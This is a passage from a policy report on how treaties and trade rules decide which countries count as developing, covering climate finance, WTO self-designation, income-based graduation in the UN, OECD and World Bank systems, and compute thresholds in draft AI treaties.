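China also said at the conference that it had provided $24.5 billion in climate support to developing countries since 2016, the first time it had formally given a figure. In *Why attempts at expanding the climate donor base fell flat at COP29*, Pettinotti credits the dispute with prompting the announcement, but adds that no developing country formally agreed to contribute to the goal, even with the assurance about status. Grimm and colleagues cite a higher estimate of about $45 billion for 2013–22, or about 6% of what the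 traditional contributors gave. The two figures cover different years, and governments have no common definition of climate finance.

The Baku text places fewer demands on rich developing countries than the 1994 ozone settlement, which urged South Korea and others not to request most of the funding. In the climate regime, such a country keeps its developing-country status, remains eligible for funding, and can contribute as much or as little as it likes.

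### The lists in 2026

Since Baku, the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc, has tried to bring the discussion back to the countries in Annex II. At the 2025 conference in Belém, Brazil, it won a two-year programme of talks on climate finance that includes developed countries' duty to pay. When the next conference opened in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, the group called for talks on how the Annex II countries should divide the burden among themselves, as Raman (2026) reports in *Climate Finance Work Programme must focus on implementing article 9.1*. Canada had argued for considering all of Article 9, including the paragraph on voluntary contributions by others.

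The talks were extended through 2028. Palmuu (2026), in *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, presents this as a big win for developing countries, though it fell far short of what they had asked for. She writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group close to the developing countries' position. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the conference's main political text collapsed after the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) record in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* that a separate item on how the parties take decisions also ended without consensus.

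Gabbatiss (2026) found in *Climate-finance pledges fall 70% as countries meet at COP31* that new pledges of public climate finance fell by more than 70% in 2026. In January of that year, the United States left the Paris Agreement and Donald Trump ordered its withdrawal from the convention itself. A country in Annex II can leave the convention on a year's notice without anyone's approval, but the parties cannot replace it with another payer unless the new payer agrees.

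Annex I now has 43 entries and Annex II has 24. The parties will review the finance goal in 2030, but the Baku decision does not require them to reconsider who has to pay.

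## Self-declared developing-country status at the World Trade Organization

The WTO has no list of developing countries and no test for them. According to an archived WTO page, members announce for themselves whether they are developed or developing, and other members can challenge a country's use of provisions meant for developing ones. The WTO's *Developing Members* page, part of a database on customs reform, names 90 developing members, including Israel, Hong Kong and Bahrain as well as Cuba and Ghana.

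A member that declares itself developing can use special and differential treatment, meaning longer deadlines or lighter obligations. The WTO's agreements contain 148 such provisions, according to *Why the US Proposal (WT/GC/W/764) Will Affect All Developing Countries* (2019) by South Centre, a Geneva think tank set up by developing countries' governments. Some provisions gave extra time that has since run out, such as the delay for patent laws, while others have no end date. A developing member can subsidise a crop by up to 10% of the value of its output before the subsidy counts against the country's limit, compared with 5% for a developed member. Under the 1994 farm agreement, developing members had to cut tariffs by an average of 24% over ten years, while developed members had to cut theirs by 36% over six.

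### What a declaration does not settle

A country can lose the use of a provision for developing countries and still keep its developing-country status, as South Korea did in 1989 under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. In the 1980s South Korea restricted beef imports under a GATT rule that lets developing countries limit imports when they are short of foreign currency. The United States, Australia and New Zealand complained, and a panel found that South Korea's finances no longer justified the restrictions. The panel did not rule on whether South Korea was a developing country.

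It is less clear whether a member could challenge the status itself. The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *Could WTO Members Challenge In the Dispute Settlement Process the Self-Election Status* (2017) describes self-designation as a consequence of sovereignty, which would oblige other states to respect the declaration. However, according to the WTO's *Least-developed countries*, an archived introduction to the organisation, other members do not necessarily accept a declaration in every WTO body. Even if a challenge succeeded, the ruling would be hard to enforce now, because the WTO's appeals body stopped working around 2020 and a government that loses a case can block the result by appealing.

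Countries cannot claim every kind of developing-country treatment by self-designation. The United Nations decides which countries are "least developed", and the WTO follows its list. A 1979 GATT decision allows rich countries to charge lower tariffs on developing countries' goods, but each rich country chooses which countries benefit. The United States removed South Korea, Singapore, Hong Kong and Taiwan from its preference scheme in 1989, and the European Union removed China in 2015. Graduation was easy in these cases because the country that grants a preference can end it without anyone else's consent.

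Countries that join later have to negotiate their terms with the existing members. China joined in 2001 as a developing country but accepted a ceiling of 8.5% on the crop subsidies described above, instead of 10%. According to a joint paper by China, India, South Africa and Venezuela, reproduced in *The continued relevance of S&DT in favour of South countries* (Raja, 2019), members that have joined since 1995 have promised a maximum rate for all their industrial tariffs, while the original members have done so for 74.5% of theirs on average. South Korea, Singapore and Kuwait were original members and did not have to negotiate such terms, but Saudi Arabia did and joined only in 2005.

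### The four American tests of 2019

In January 2019 the United States criticized self-declaration in a paper called *Self-Declared Development Status Risks Institutional Irrelevance*. It argued that growth had broken down the old division between an industrial North and a developing South. Some countries had advanced enormously, while 41% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were still in extreme poverty in 2015, yet all self-declared developing members could claim the same flexibilities.

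The United States followed with a draft decision on 15 February, Miles (2019) reported for Reuters in *US drafts WTO reform to halt handouts for big and rich states*. Under the version revised that November, *Procedures to Strengthen the Negotiating Function of the WTO* (United States, 2019), a member that met any one of four tests would give up special treatment in current and future negotiations but keep what it had under existing agreements.

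| Test | Self-declared developing members that met it in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Member of the OECD, or in the process of joining | Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Israel, Mexico, South Korea, Turkey |
| Member of the G20, a forum of large economies | Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Turkey |
| "High income" in the World Bank's classification | Singapore, South Korea, all six Gulf states, Israel, Chile, Panama, Barbados and others |
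| At least 0.5% of world trade in goods | Sixteen members, from China (11.5%) down to South Africa (0.53%) |

Unlike the February text, the November revision ended a country's special treatment only after it had met the income or trade test for three years in a row, so one unusual year would not be enough. But a country that lost special treatment could not regain it. The World Bank classified Panama as high-income in 2018, 2019 and 2020, then moved it back down in 2021. By then Panama would have permanently lost special treatment.

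South Centre's *Which WTO Members Are Covered by Conditions i-iv* (2019) names 34 developing members that would have lost access. Kwa and Lunenborg's *Why the US Proposals on Development will Affect all Developing Countries* (2019) puts their share of the world's population at 53.6%. Including the Philippines seems to be a mistake, because it had 0.45% of world trade by South Centre's own figures and met no other test. The correct count is probably 33 members with about 52% of the world's population.

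South Korea was the only self-declared developing member that met all four tests. Singapore and the six Gulf states met the income test, so this one decision would have ended developing-country status for the eight rich countries that the ozone regime has never reclassified.

South Centre called the criteria arbitrary, pointing out that the G20 is a summit that took its present form to deal with a financial crisis, and that its members differ greatly in development. The objection is fair but has little effect on the result, because every developing country in the G20 also met at least one of the other tests. Argentina did so only because it was briefly in the high-income group.

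The objection to the trade test is much more serious, because a country's share of world trade is a reasonable measure of how much its tariffs matter to other countries but a poor measure of whether its government can cope with a new obligation. The 0.5% threshold was about $179 billion in combined exports and imports. India's trade was four times that, mostly because of its large population, while its income per person was around $2,000. Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia met only this test.

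South Centre was also alarmed by a sentence that allowed negotiators to exclude other members from special treatment in talks on particular sectors. It feared that Benin and Burkina Faso, which are among the poorest members, could lose their flexibilities on cotton because each has more than 3% of world cotton exports. The sentence only permits members to agree to such exclusions, which they could have done without it.

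### The reply from China, India and others

In a joint paper released on 18 February 2019, China, India, South Africa and Venezuela called for development to be measured per person. Six more countries, including Kenya and Pakistan, had signed on by March. Income per person in 2017 was $59,531 in the United States and below $10,000 in China, India, South Africa and Brazil. American farm support was $60,586 per farmer, compared with $863 in China and $227 in India.

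They also argued that rich members had long enjoyed special treatment under other names. In 1955 the GATT's members exempted the United States from the ban on farm import quotas, supposedly temporarily, and it used the exemption for almost 40 years. Rich countries kept quotas on textiles for even longer. The current farm agreement lets developed members give nearly $160 billion a year in trade-distorting subsidies, more than 90% of the world total for that category. Most developing members have no such allowance.

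The four governments based their legal argument on the clause of the WTO's founding agreement that requires it to follow the GATT's customary practices. They said self-declaration was one of those practices, so no other member may interfere with a country's decision. This claim goes further than the WTO's own page, which allows challenges to the use of particular provisions, and the beef case shows that members did interfere under the GATT. India argued more simply in *Statement by India* (Permanent Mission of India, 2020) that special treatment is a right written into the treaties and that developing countries made concessions in return for it.

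The figures strongly support India's claim to developing-country status, but not Singapore's or Qatar's. Including those two countries would have weakened the income comparison. Yet the paper includes Singapore when it shows how few of the world's top 100 universities are in developing countries, and Singapore's two make up half of that total.

Neither side changed its position. The Institute for International Trade (2021), at the University of Adelaide, counted nine such exchanges between February 2019 and December 2020. It thought members would do better to settle special treatment separately in each negotiation.

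### Giving up future claims and keeping the label

The draft decision was not adopted, but the United States got some of what it wanted from individual governments. Brazil was among the first. In a joint statement after Trump and Bolsonaro met on 19 March 2019, Brazil agreed to begin forgoing special treatment in WTO negotiations, and Trump supported its bid to join the OECD. Two weeks later, Agência Brasil's *Brazil Foreign Ministry to forego special treatment at WTO* (2019) quoted the foreign ministry as saying that flexibilities under existing agreements were unaffected.

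In July, Trump increased the pressure with a memorandum, *Reforming Developing-Country Status in the World Trade Organization*. Unless the WTO made substantial progress within 90 days, the United States would stop treating members as developing countries if it judged that they were not. His examples included Singapore, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry responded in September. Its *Singapore Reaffirms Commitment to Work with Like-Minded Partners* (2019) still describes the country as developing because it is small, has no natural resources and relies heavily on trade. But Singapore promised not to seek special treatment in current or future talks, which it said was already its practice.

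South Korea followed on 25 October, around the time the deadline expired. According to CGTN's *South Korea to give up developing nation status at WTO* (2019), the finance minister, Hong Nam-ki, stressed that the country was not giving up the status, only any special treatment in future negotiations. It kept its existing privileges. South Korea had held the status since 1995 mainly to protect its farmers, and the South China Morning Post reported that Hong promised to protect rice as far as possible in future talks. T20 Italy (2021), a group of think tanks that advised the G20, adds Taiwan to the members that promised to forgo special treatment in future negotiations.

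These promises resemble South Korea's 1994 promise not to ask the ozone fund for most of its money. They require governments to give up little immediately, and keeping them depends on the government that made them. Bessa (2023), a student thesis from the University of Brasília, refers to Brazil renouncing and then resuming developing-country status between 2019 and 2023. If Brazil did take back its promise, it didn't need any other member's agreement, because the promise had not changed a treaty.

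### China's announcement of September 2025

On 23 September 2025, Premier Li Qiang told a meeting at the United Nations that China would also not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. Fortune (2025) described this as removing an obstacle to agreement with the United States on reforming the organisation. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, called it a pivotal moment.

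In Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025), China's envoy Li Yihong said that China remains a developing country, at the WTO and everywhere else, and keeps its rights under existing agreements. The position paper that China filed the next day, quoted at length in Kanth's *China waives S&DT rights in WTO talks, reaffirms developing status* (2025), also preserves solutions already agreed with other members in unfinished talks. It denies that the decision sets a precedent for any other treaty. China therefore conceded nothing on its place in the ozone regime, a status the United States had challenged two years earlier.

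Several negotiators told Kanth that the decision might not mean much, since the WTO had few negotiations under way. In the largest, on fishing subsidies, China had already offered to forgo special treatment if the final rules met its main concerns. In *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, written for Sweden's trade board, Lenk thinks China did lose a tactical advantage, because it can no longer demand easier terms on farming, industry or services. He adds that people dispute how much such demands ever changed the outcome of negotiations.

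The United States asked for more within three months. Kanth (2025), in *US launches "maximalist" assault, calls for reforms on its own terms*, reports that a December 2025 US reform paper would limit special treatment to the least-developed countries. This is far stricter than the 2019 tests, under which Kenya or Sri Lanka would have kept access. The reform paper, from the US trade representative's office (USTR, 2025), also prioritizes agreements among willing members only, which others could join when ready.

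### The ministerial conference of 2026

Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026 and left self-designation unchanged. The Geneva Graduate Institute describes a deepening split in which the United States blames the practice for the WTO's dysfunction and China warns that outside criteria would marginalise the most vulnerable members. The conference ended without an overall declaration or agreement on its main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

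The proposed reform text would not have settled the matter, because it covered special treatment but deferred substantive recommendations to the next ministerial conference, according to Down To Earth's *WTO MC14*. The text failed because the United States would not endorse it without a deal on electronic commerce, and members could not agree on one, according to the Centre for European Reform's *WTO Reform After Yaoundé* (2026).

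According to China's Ministry of Commerce, ministers adopted decisions on fisheries subsidies, small economies, and special treatment under the existing agreements on food safety and product standards. Members can apparently still agree on how particular provisions should work, as long as they don't have to decide which countries count as developing.

The chair recommended that members adopt the reform text in Geneva by May, but they were still arguing over the basics in the summer. Kanth (2026) reports in *Majority reject WTO reform proposals amid credibility concerns* that a large majority rejected any change to self-designated special treatment at meetings around the start of July. He places China in a small group of mostly richer members that favour reform.

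The WTO (2026) reported that by late October the official leading the talks on development was still holding small meetings to identify themes for discussion. Trade β Blog (2026) described the talks as "rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement". The WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026) describes a 26 November discussion of two proposals from poorer countries, on customs valuation and on import limits during currency shortages. Neither proposal would change which countries qualify for developing-country status.

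### Scheduling duties one at a time

The Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since February 2017, shows how negotiators can make a country's status matter less. It requires members to simplify customs procedures, for example by publishing their rules, clearing goods before they arrive and letting traders file all their papers in one place. Each developing member sorts these duties into three categories:

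- Category A covers duties that it will meet as soon as the agreement takes effect. Least-developed countries get one more year.
- Category B covers duties that it will meet by a later date, which it chooses and publishes.
- Category C covers duties for which it needs both more time and outside help. It has to say what help it needs, and the date comes after arrangements with donors.

A country might put the publication of its rules in Category A, a single office for traders' papers in Category B with a date three years away, and a computer system for choosing which containers to inspect in Category C. It must tell the other members in advance if it is going to miss a date. A developing member can extend a deadline once by up to 18 months without their approval, and a least-developed member by up to three years. A committee considers requests for longer extensions. If the promised help does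 not arrive and the country still cannot comply, a group of experts examines the case.

Only self-declared developing and least-developed members can use Categories B and C of the Trade Facilitation Agreement, but that status does not delay all their obligations. A government has to name each duty it cannot yet meet, and a rich country that listed many would look incompetent. China put 94% of the provisions in Category A and four in Category B, asked for no help, and says it met those four well ahead of schedule. In the 2019 paper, China and its co-authors cited the agreement as proof that self-declaration does not stop members from reaching deals.

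The weakness of the Trade Facilitation Agreement is that countries choose their own implementation dates, and the agreement sets no maximum delay for Category B commitments. The main restraints on long delays are embarrassment and most governments' own desire for faster customs. An AI agreement could let countries phase in reporting and inspection duties this way, but not a cap on training runs, because a cap cannot be split into parts.

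### A share of the world's catch

The Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, which took effect on 15 September 2025, adds to self-designation a threshold of 0.8% of the world's marine catch by volume, measured by the latest data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. With a world catch of roughly 80 million tonnes a year, the threshold is about 640,000 tonnes.

The 0.8% catch threshold has little effect so far. A developing member at or below it may report the extra information that the agreement requires, such as the kind of fishing it subsidises, every four years instead of with each regular subsidy report. It must still obey the bans on subsidies for illegal fishing and for fishing depleted stocks. For two years, other members cannot bring cases against any developing member, whatever its catch, over such subsidies for fishing in its own waters.

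The same threshold would have a larger role in a second set of rules restricting subsidies that help fleets grow too large, which members have been negotiating since 2022. In the drafts, a developing member at or below 0.8% is exempt. It loses the exemption after three consecutive years above the threshold and regains it after three consecutive years below. Graduation would be both automatic and reversible, which it is not under the ozone regime or the climate convention.

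South Korea catches about 1.3 million tonnes of fish a year and would be over the line. Oman has probably been over it in recent years too. Singapore, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates are wealthy but catch few fish, so they would be far under it. Exempting them does almost no damage to fish stocks, although an income test would not exempt them.

India is the difficult case because its share of the total catch is well above 0.8% but it also has millions of poor fishers. It has argued for a long transition and for taking population into account. Catch share shows which countries' subsidies can do the most harm to fish stocks. Helping poor fishers as well requires separate exemptions for small-scale fishing, which the drafts include.

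### What self-designation gained and what it cost

Defenders of self-designation mainly argue that it encouraged countries to join the WTO. The 2019 joint paper argues that the WTO could not have grown to its present size without it, and South Centre says that some countries might never have joined. Neither names a country that would have stayed out. The experience of later entrants suggests otherwise, since China and many others accepted stricter terms than the founding members had accepted. Market access probably attracted them far more than developing-country status did.

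The claim is more convincing for the talks that created the WTO in 1994. Developing countries had to accept a whole package of agreements, including patent rules that many of them disliked, and extra time was part of what they got in return. Self-designation also spared negotiators a quarrel over which countries were developing, because each government could decide for itself. Under the ozone agreements, the parties had to decide separately on Turkey, South Africa and several former Soviet republics.

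The best evidence against blaming self-declared status for deadlock at the WTO comes from the Doha Round, the broad trade talks that began in 2001. They broke down in July 2008, largely over how easily developing countries could raise farm tariffs when imports surged. India and China wanted a generous rule, which the United States refused, though it might have accepted one for small, poor importers. But India would have counted as developing under almost any sensible definition, so a better test would not have removed the United States' main opponent.

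American officials blamed the paralysis of WTO negotiations on more than self-designation. In *Statement As Delivered by Ambassador Dennis Shea*, Shea (2020) called the causes complex and varied, and his list included the conduct of the appeals body and members' failure to report their policies. Members have meanwhile concluded agreements on customs and fisheries that include special treatment for developing countries.

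The renunciations are a rough test of the American argument. If claims to developing-country status by large or rich members had been the main obstacle, talks should have become easier once South Korea, Singapore and then China gave theirs up. Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026), which follows the reform talks since 2022, finds that members have failed to narrow their differences, even over what needs reforming. This is weak evidence, because China's promise is little more than a year old and India has made none, but it suggests that status was one of several causes of the deadlock and probably not the largest.

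Self-designation may have harmed poorer members more than it has harmed the United States. The joint paper criticizes most special-treatment provisions as vague, unenforceable promises of best efforts. One likely reason is that a rich country has to assume any precise concession it offers to Senegal will also be open to Singapore.

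## Income tests that graduate countries automatically

South Korea, Singapore and the six Gulf states still have developing-country treatment in the ozone and climate regimes, but all eight had left the OECD's list of aid recipients by 2011. That list uses an income test, so a country starts to graduate when its income rises above a threshold, whether or not its government wants to leave. The World Bank's income groups, the United Nations' test for least developed countries (LDCs) and Annex VII of the WTO's subsidies agreement also rely on income. But in two of these four systems, governments have to approve a country's exit, and they often postpone it.

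| Test | Line for leaving | Who computes it, and how often | Protection against brief spikes | What happens at exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank high-income group | About $14,400 per person | World Bank, every July | Exchange rates averaged over three years | The country gets a new label |
| OECD aid list | The same line | OECD, from World Bank figures, every three years | Three years in a row above the line | Aid stops counting as official aid the next January |
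| UN least developed countries | $1,346 per person, plus two indices | UN expert committee, every three years | Three-year average income, two reviews in a row | LDC benefits end, some after a further transition |
| WTO Annex VII | $1,000 per person in 1990 dollars | WTO Secretariat, every year | Three years in a row at or above the line | A ban on export subsidies applies at once |

### The World Bank's income groups

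The World Bank sorts 218 economies into low, lower-middle, upper-middle and high-income groups by GNI per capita. Its data staff update the groups every 1 July using estimates for the previous calendar year, according to its *Who moves up and why* (2026). In the July 2026 edition, the low-income group ends at $1,175 and the lower-middle group at $4,635, according to Shankar IAS Parliament's *World Bank Income Classification, 2026* (2026), a guide for Indian civil service candidates. The high-income threshold was $13,935 a year earlier. If it rose by about 3%, like the others, it is now near $14,400.

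The World Bank raises its income thresholds each year in line with inflation in China, Japan, Britain, the United States and the euro area, so countries do not move into a higher group just because prices rise. That could have happened under the Swiss proposal for climate finance if it had used current dollars.

The Bank converts incomes into dollars at a three-year average exchange rate, adjusted for inflation, to soften the effect of currency swings. Suppose income is 140,000 pesos per person, there is no inflation anywhere, and the currency falls from 10 to 15 pesos to the dollar. At the new rate, income drops from $14,000 to $9,333. The Bank would instead divide by the average of 10, 10 and 15, which gives $12,000. If the peso stays at 15, the figure falls to $10,500 the next year and $9,333 the year after, so averaging delays the full effect of a lasting fall by two years.

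It does not address errors in the underlying statistics. Jordan moved up a group in July 2026 largely because its statisticians found that the economy was nearly 10% larger than they had thought. Togo moved up because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7%, which alone raises measured income per person by about 13% without making anyone richer.

No government has to approve a country's move to a new income group. The consequences come from lenders, donors and treaties that use the World Bank's figures, since the new label creates no duty by itself.

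### The OECD's aid list

The OECD's Development Assistance Committee (DAC), a group of donor governments, decides which countries can receive aid that counts as official development assistance (ODA). Under the OECD's *DAC List of ODA Recipients*, the committee reviews the list every three years and removes countries that have been above the World Bank's high-income line for three consecutive years. EU members are ineligible at any income, and least developed countries stay on the list regardless of income.

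Removal also requires consensus among the donors and takes effect the following January, according to the OECD's *Draft Vision and Update on Discussions on Country eligibility and ODA graduation* (2026). The recipient is not a member of the committee, so it cannot veto its own removal. This is the main reason donors could remove Singapore and Kuwait from the aid list when the ozone regime could not graduate them.

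Donors can keep helping a country after its removal from the list, but they cannot report the money as official aid. This restriction matters to governments that have promised to spend a set share of national income on aid or whose laws reserve certain budgets for listed countries.

The process is slow. Guyana and Panama rose above the line in 2022 and were due to be proposed for removal in 2026 if they stayed above it until 2025, according to the OECD's *DAC List of ODA Recipients for reporting 2025 flows* (2025). But the OECD has postponed the review to 2027 (Carreon, *Palau’s OECD Graduation Delayed as Review Postponed to 2027*), so the two countries could leave in January 2028 at the earliest, about six years after they crossed the line.

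### Annex VII and India's export subsidies

Annex VII is the most automatic of the tests that carry a legal penalty. The WTO bans subsidies that depend on exporting, but the annex exempts least developed countries and a fixed list of other poor members, including Kenya, Pakistan and, originally, India. Listed countries lose the exemption when their income reaches $1,000 per person. In 2001, ministers agreed to measure income in 1990 dollars and to require three consecutive years at or above the line. A country regains the exemption if its income falls below $1,000. The WTO Secretariat does the calculation each year from World Bank data, and members do not vote on the result.

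In 2017 the Secretariat's figures showed that India had been above the line in 2013, 2014 and 2015. India accepted the figures but kept its subsidies, arguing that it now had eight years to phase them out, the same period the agreement had given other developing members from 1995. The United States brought a case, and in October 2019 a panel ruled that the eight-year period had ended for everyone at the start of 2003, which left India with no transition period. The panel told India to withdraw the subsidies within 90 to 180 days.

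India appealed a few weeks before the WTO's appeals body stopped working, so the ruling never took effect, and the two governments settled the dispute in 2023. The formula had worked as intended. The case was about what a country should do immediately after graduating, which the drafters had not made clear.

### The least-developed-country test

The UN's test is more cautious, with more criteria and much longer notice. Its Committee for Development Policy, a body of experts, reviews countries every three years on three measures:

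- Average GNI per capita over three years. In the 2024 review, a country had to be below $1,088 to enter the category and above $1,306 to leave, according to the United Nations' *Least Developed Countries Category*.
- A human assets index, which covers health and education. The line is 60 or below for entry and 66 or above for exit.
- An economic and environmental vulnerability index, on which a high score is bad. The line is 36 or above for entry and 32 or below for exit.

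The gaps between the entry and exit thresholds prevent a country near them from moving in and out at every review. The UN Committee for Development Policy (2023) kept these gaps unchanged for the two indices. By 2026 the income threshold for leaving had risen to $1,346.

A country becomes eligible to graduate when it passes two of the three measures at two consecutive reviews. A very high income is enough by itself if the UN Committee for Development Policy thinks it will last. The committee then recommends graduation, the UN's Economic and Social Council endorses the recommendation, and the General Assembly takes note of it. The country normally graduates three years later, though the Assembly can allow more time. It keeps every benefit until then, according to the committee's *LDC Graduation Assessment for Lao PDR* (2025).

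Laos, which had been in the category since 1971, took more than eight years to go through the procedure:

1. At the 2018 review, it passed on income and human assets for the first time.
2. In February 2021 it passed all three measures. Its income was $2,449 per person, twice the exit line of $1,222, according to UN DESA's *Country profile*. The committee recommended graduation.
3. On 24 November 2021, the General Assembly set a date five years ahead instead of the usual three, because of the pandemic.
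4. In 2023 Laos completed a plan for managing the loss of benefits. The UN Committee for Development Policy (2024) found that it had made significant progress but was having difficulty with its currency and its debts.
5. On 24 November 2026 it graduated. It was the ninth country ever to do so, and 43 remain in the category, according to the WTO (2026).

Laos probably lost little that day. Most of its exports go to Asian neighbours under trade agreements that do not depend on LDC status, and most of its aid does not depend on that status either. The EU, which bought about 7% of its exports in 2013–17, will keep giving Laos duty-free access for at least three years after graduation. After that, most exports to the EU will face tariffs, and clothing, the largest category, will also have to meet stricter rules on where its materials come from. A WTO programme that helps poor countries trade will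 support Laos for up to five more years.

### Where income gives the wrong answer

The Lao economy grew by an average of 5.6% a year between 2015 and 2025, according to Xinhua's *Laos graduates from LDC status after decades of development progress* (2026). But the government expected income per person to be about $1,985 at the end of 2025, according to The Laotian Times' *Laos Sets Timeline for LDC Graduation, Begins Work on Readiness Assessment* (2025). That is 19% below the figure in the 2021 review. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the UN uses a three-year average, but the fall in the currency explains most of the difference. Laos was far enough above the income threshold for this not to matter, but a country that had only just passed could have failed because of the exchange rate alone.

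Oil income has caused bigger errors. Equatorial Guinea graduated in 2017 because of its oil income, although it met neither of the other two graduation criteria. Angola was also due to graduate on income alone, but oil prices fell, and by the 2024 review it no longer qualified. Because its graduation had been delayed, Angola did not lose its benefits while its income was falling.

The committee has since made it harder to graduate on income alone. A country needed twice the normal graduation threshold in 2021, or $2,444, and three times the threshold in 2024, or $3,918. Nobody knows yet whether this is enough, because neither of the countries that have graduated since then relied on income alone.

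Small islands such as Tuvalu can have a high income per person because their populations are small. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and earns much of its income by selling fishing rights to foreign fleets, but this money does not give it many engineers or protect it from storms. The committee first recommended Tuvalu's graduation in 2012 and has also recommended Kiribati's, but according to UN DESA (2025) the Economic and Social Council was still considering both in 2024.

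Adding more measures has not fully solved this, because a country needs to pass only two of the three. Solomon Islands, due to leave in December 2027, passes on income and human assets, but Dayant, an economist at Australia's Lowy Institute, describes its economic resilience as weak.

The OECD test has no second measure. OECD donors approved the removal of Nauru, another tiny Pacific state, and then postponed it. In November 2025 they accepted a proposal from Australia and New Zealand to keep Nauru eligible, which may have preserved tens of millions of dollars in aid for the country, according to RNZ (2025). Donors can therefore correct a bad result, but a country's treatment may then depend on whether it has allies on the committee.

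### Notice periods and requests for delay

Bangladesh has the most to lose from leaving the LDC category because it sells large quantities of clothing to Europe duty-free. LightCastle Partners (2026), a consultancy, puts Bangladesh's income at $2,921 per person, more than double the $1,346 threshold, and the country also clears both indices by wide margins. It first met the criteria in 2018 and was due to leave on 24 November 2026, after the same five-year wait as Laos.

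On 18 February 2026, a day after taking office, a new government asked for three more years. Its reasons included political disruption, a fragile economy and a projected loss of $17.5 billion a year in exports, according to the Atlantic Council. Nepal made a similar request in May.

The UN's experts accepted that Bangladesh should have more time if it carried out reforms, but thought a shorter extension would serve it better, because staying in the category would delay its move into higher-value industries. They noted that all five earlier extensions had been for three years, according to The Financial Express' *UN CDP suggests shorter deferral* (2026). On 29 October the General Assembly gave both countries the full three years. No government spoke against it, bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh's LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026) reports, and France, Canada and the EU supported it while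 urging Bangladesh to continue its reforms.

Bangladesh would have graduated in November if the Assembly had done nothing. Laos, which did not ask for more time, graduated on schedule. The vote to give Bangladesh more time suggests that expiry dates, in an AI agreement or elsewhere, are weak when renewal places little burden on the other parties and refusing it would offend a friendly government.

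Long notice has not made exit easy for Bangladesh either. By November 2029 it will be 11 years since Bangladesh first passed the test, but its exporters will have kept full benefits throughout and so had limited reason to adjust. If the EU also allows three years of duty-free access after graduation, that access will last until late 2032. Gradually reducing benefits during the notice period would probably prepare exporters better than another extension. But waits are getting longer. According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, the committee now thinks countries need at least five years to prepare, and perhaps three more after a shock.

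The OECD's donors have also decided to give countries more notice before they leave the list of aid recipients. Critics say that the list's income test can push countries off "financial cliffs" if they lose aid before they can borrow on reasonable terms. Under the OECD's *Strengthened Process for Graduation from the DAC List of ODA Recipients* (2025), the OECD will warn a country's finance minister nine years before its expected exit and encourage the government to draw up a plan, with a progress report three years before the exit. Because the process began in 2025, no country can leave with the full nine years' notice before 2034. The donors had already agreed that a country could return to the list if its income fell below the threshold again.

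The donors left the income test unchanged in that reform, but by December 2025 they were considering seven ways to change the system. They now favour keeping income as the trigger and adding a few indicators of other weaknesses. There is strong support for including exposure to climate and environmental damage, but opinions differ on debt, dependence on aid and inequality. The OECD's own review notes that adding indicators conflicts with the nine-year warning, because forecasts exist for income but not for most of the others. The change could therefore make the test fairer but give countries less notice of when they will graduate.

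### What income can decide in an AI agreement

An AI agreement could use the World Bank's income figures at almost no cost. They cover nearly every country, come out on a fixed date and roughly indicate whether a government can pay inspectors, train customs officers to recognise advanced chips and keep a register of data centres. Income is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding which countries should get money or extra time for these tasks.

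Even for this purpose, income per person can mislead, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. Suppose a national inspection office costs $2 million a year. A rich island with 12,000 people and an income of $20,000 each has a national income of $240 million, so the office would take almost 1% of it. Bangladesh has roughly 170 million people and a national income of about $500 billion, so the same office would take about 0.0004%. Bangladesh might still lack specialists, but it has far more people to recruit from. A funding rule should therefore use total income as well as income per person.

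Income is a poor guide to whether a country could host dangerous AI development. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips, which even a government on the LDC list could afford to exceed. A foreign company could also build a far larger data centre in a poor country with its own money. The host's GNI per capita might hardly change, because GNI counts the income of a country's residents and excludes profits that go to foreign owners.

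Income does not measure who controls computing power, either. A company can train a model on rented chips in another country, and its home government may have more influence over the work than the host government does. Companies in two countries with the same GNI per capita can therefore have very different capacities to train models.

The delays built into income tests would also be a problem for AI agreements. Three-year averages and repeated reviews make sense for aid, where the danger is withdrawing help too early. But a company can build a large data centre in a year or two. If a country were exempt from reporting until it had spent three years above an income threshold, a company could build the centre there, train a model and leave before the country's status came up for review.

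## Computing power as a test for AI obligations

An AI agreement could use computing power instead of income to determine which countries get extra time to meet their obligations. Most draft agreements already limit computing power, but the limits apply to a training run or a cluster of chips, not to a country. Negotiators would first have to agree on how to add up a country's computing power.

### Limits in the draft agreements

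*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds numerical limits in four. One is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Another, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), proposes a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs. The last two are *A Narrow Path* (2025), by the campaigner Andrea Miotti and others, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The last two state their cluster limits in operations per second, which the table converts into approximate H100-equivalents.

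| Draft | Oversight of training above | Ban on training above | Oversight of clusters above | Ban on clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 100 | About 10,000 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 1,000 | About 100,000 |

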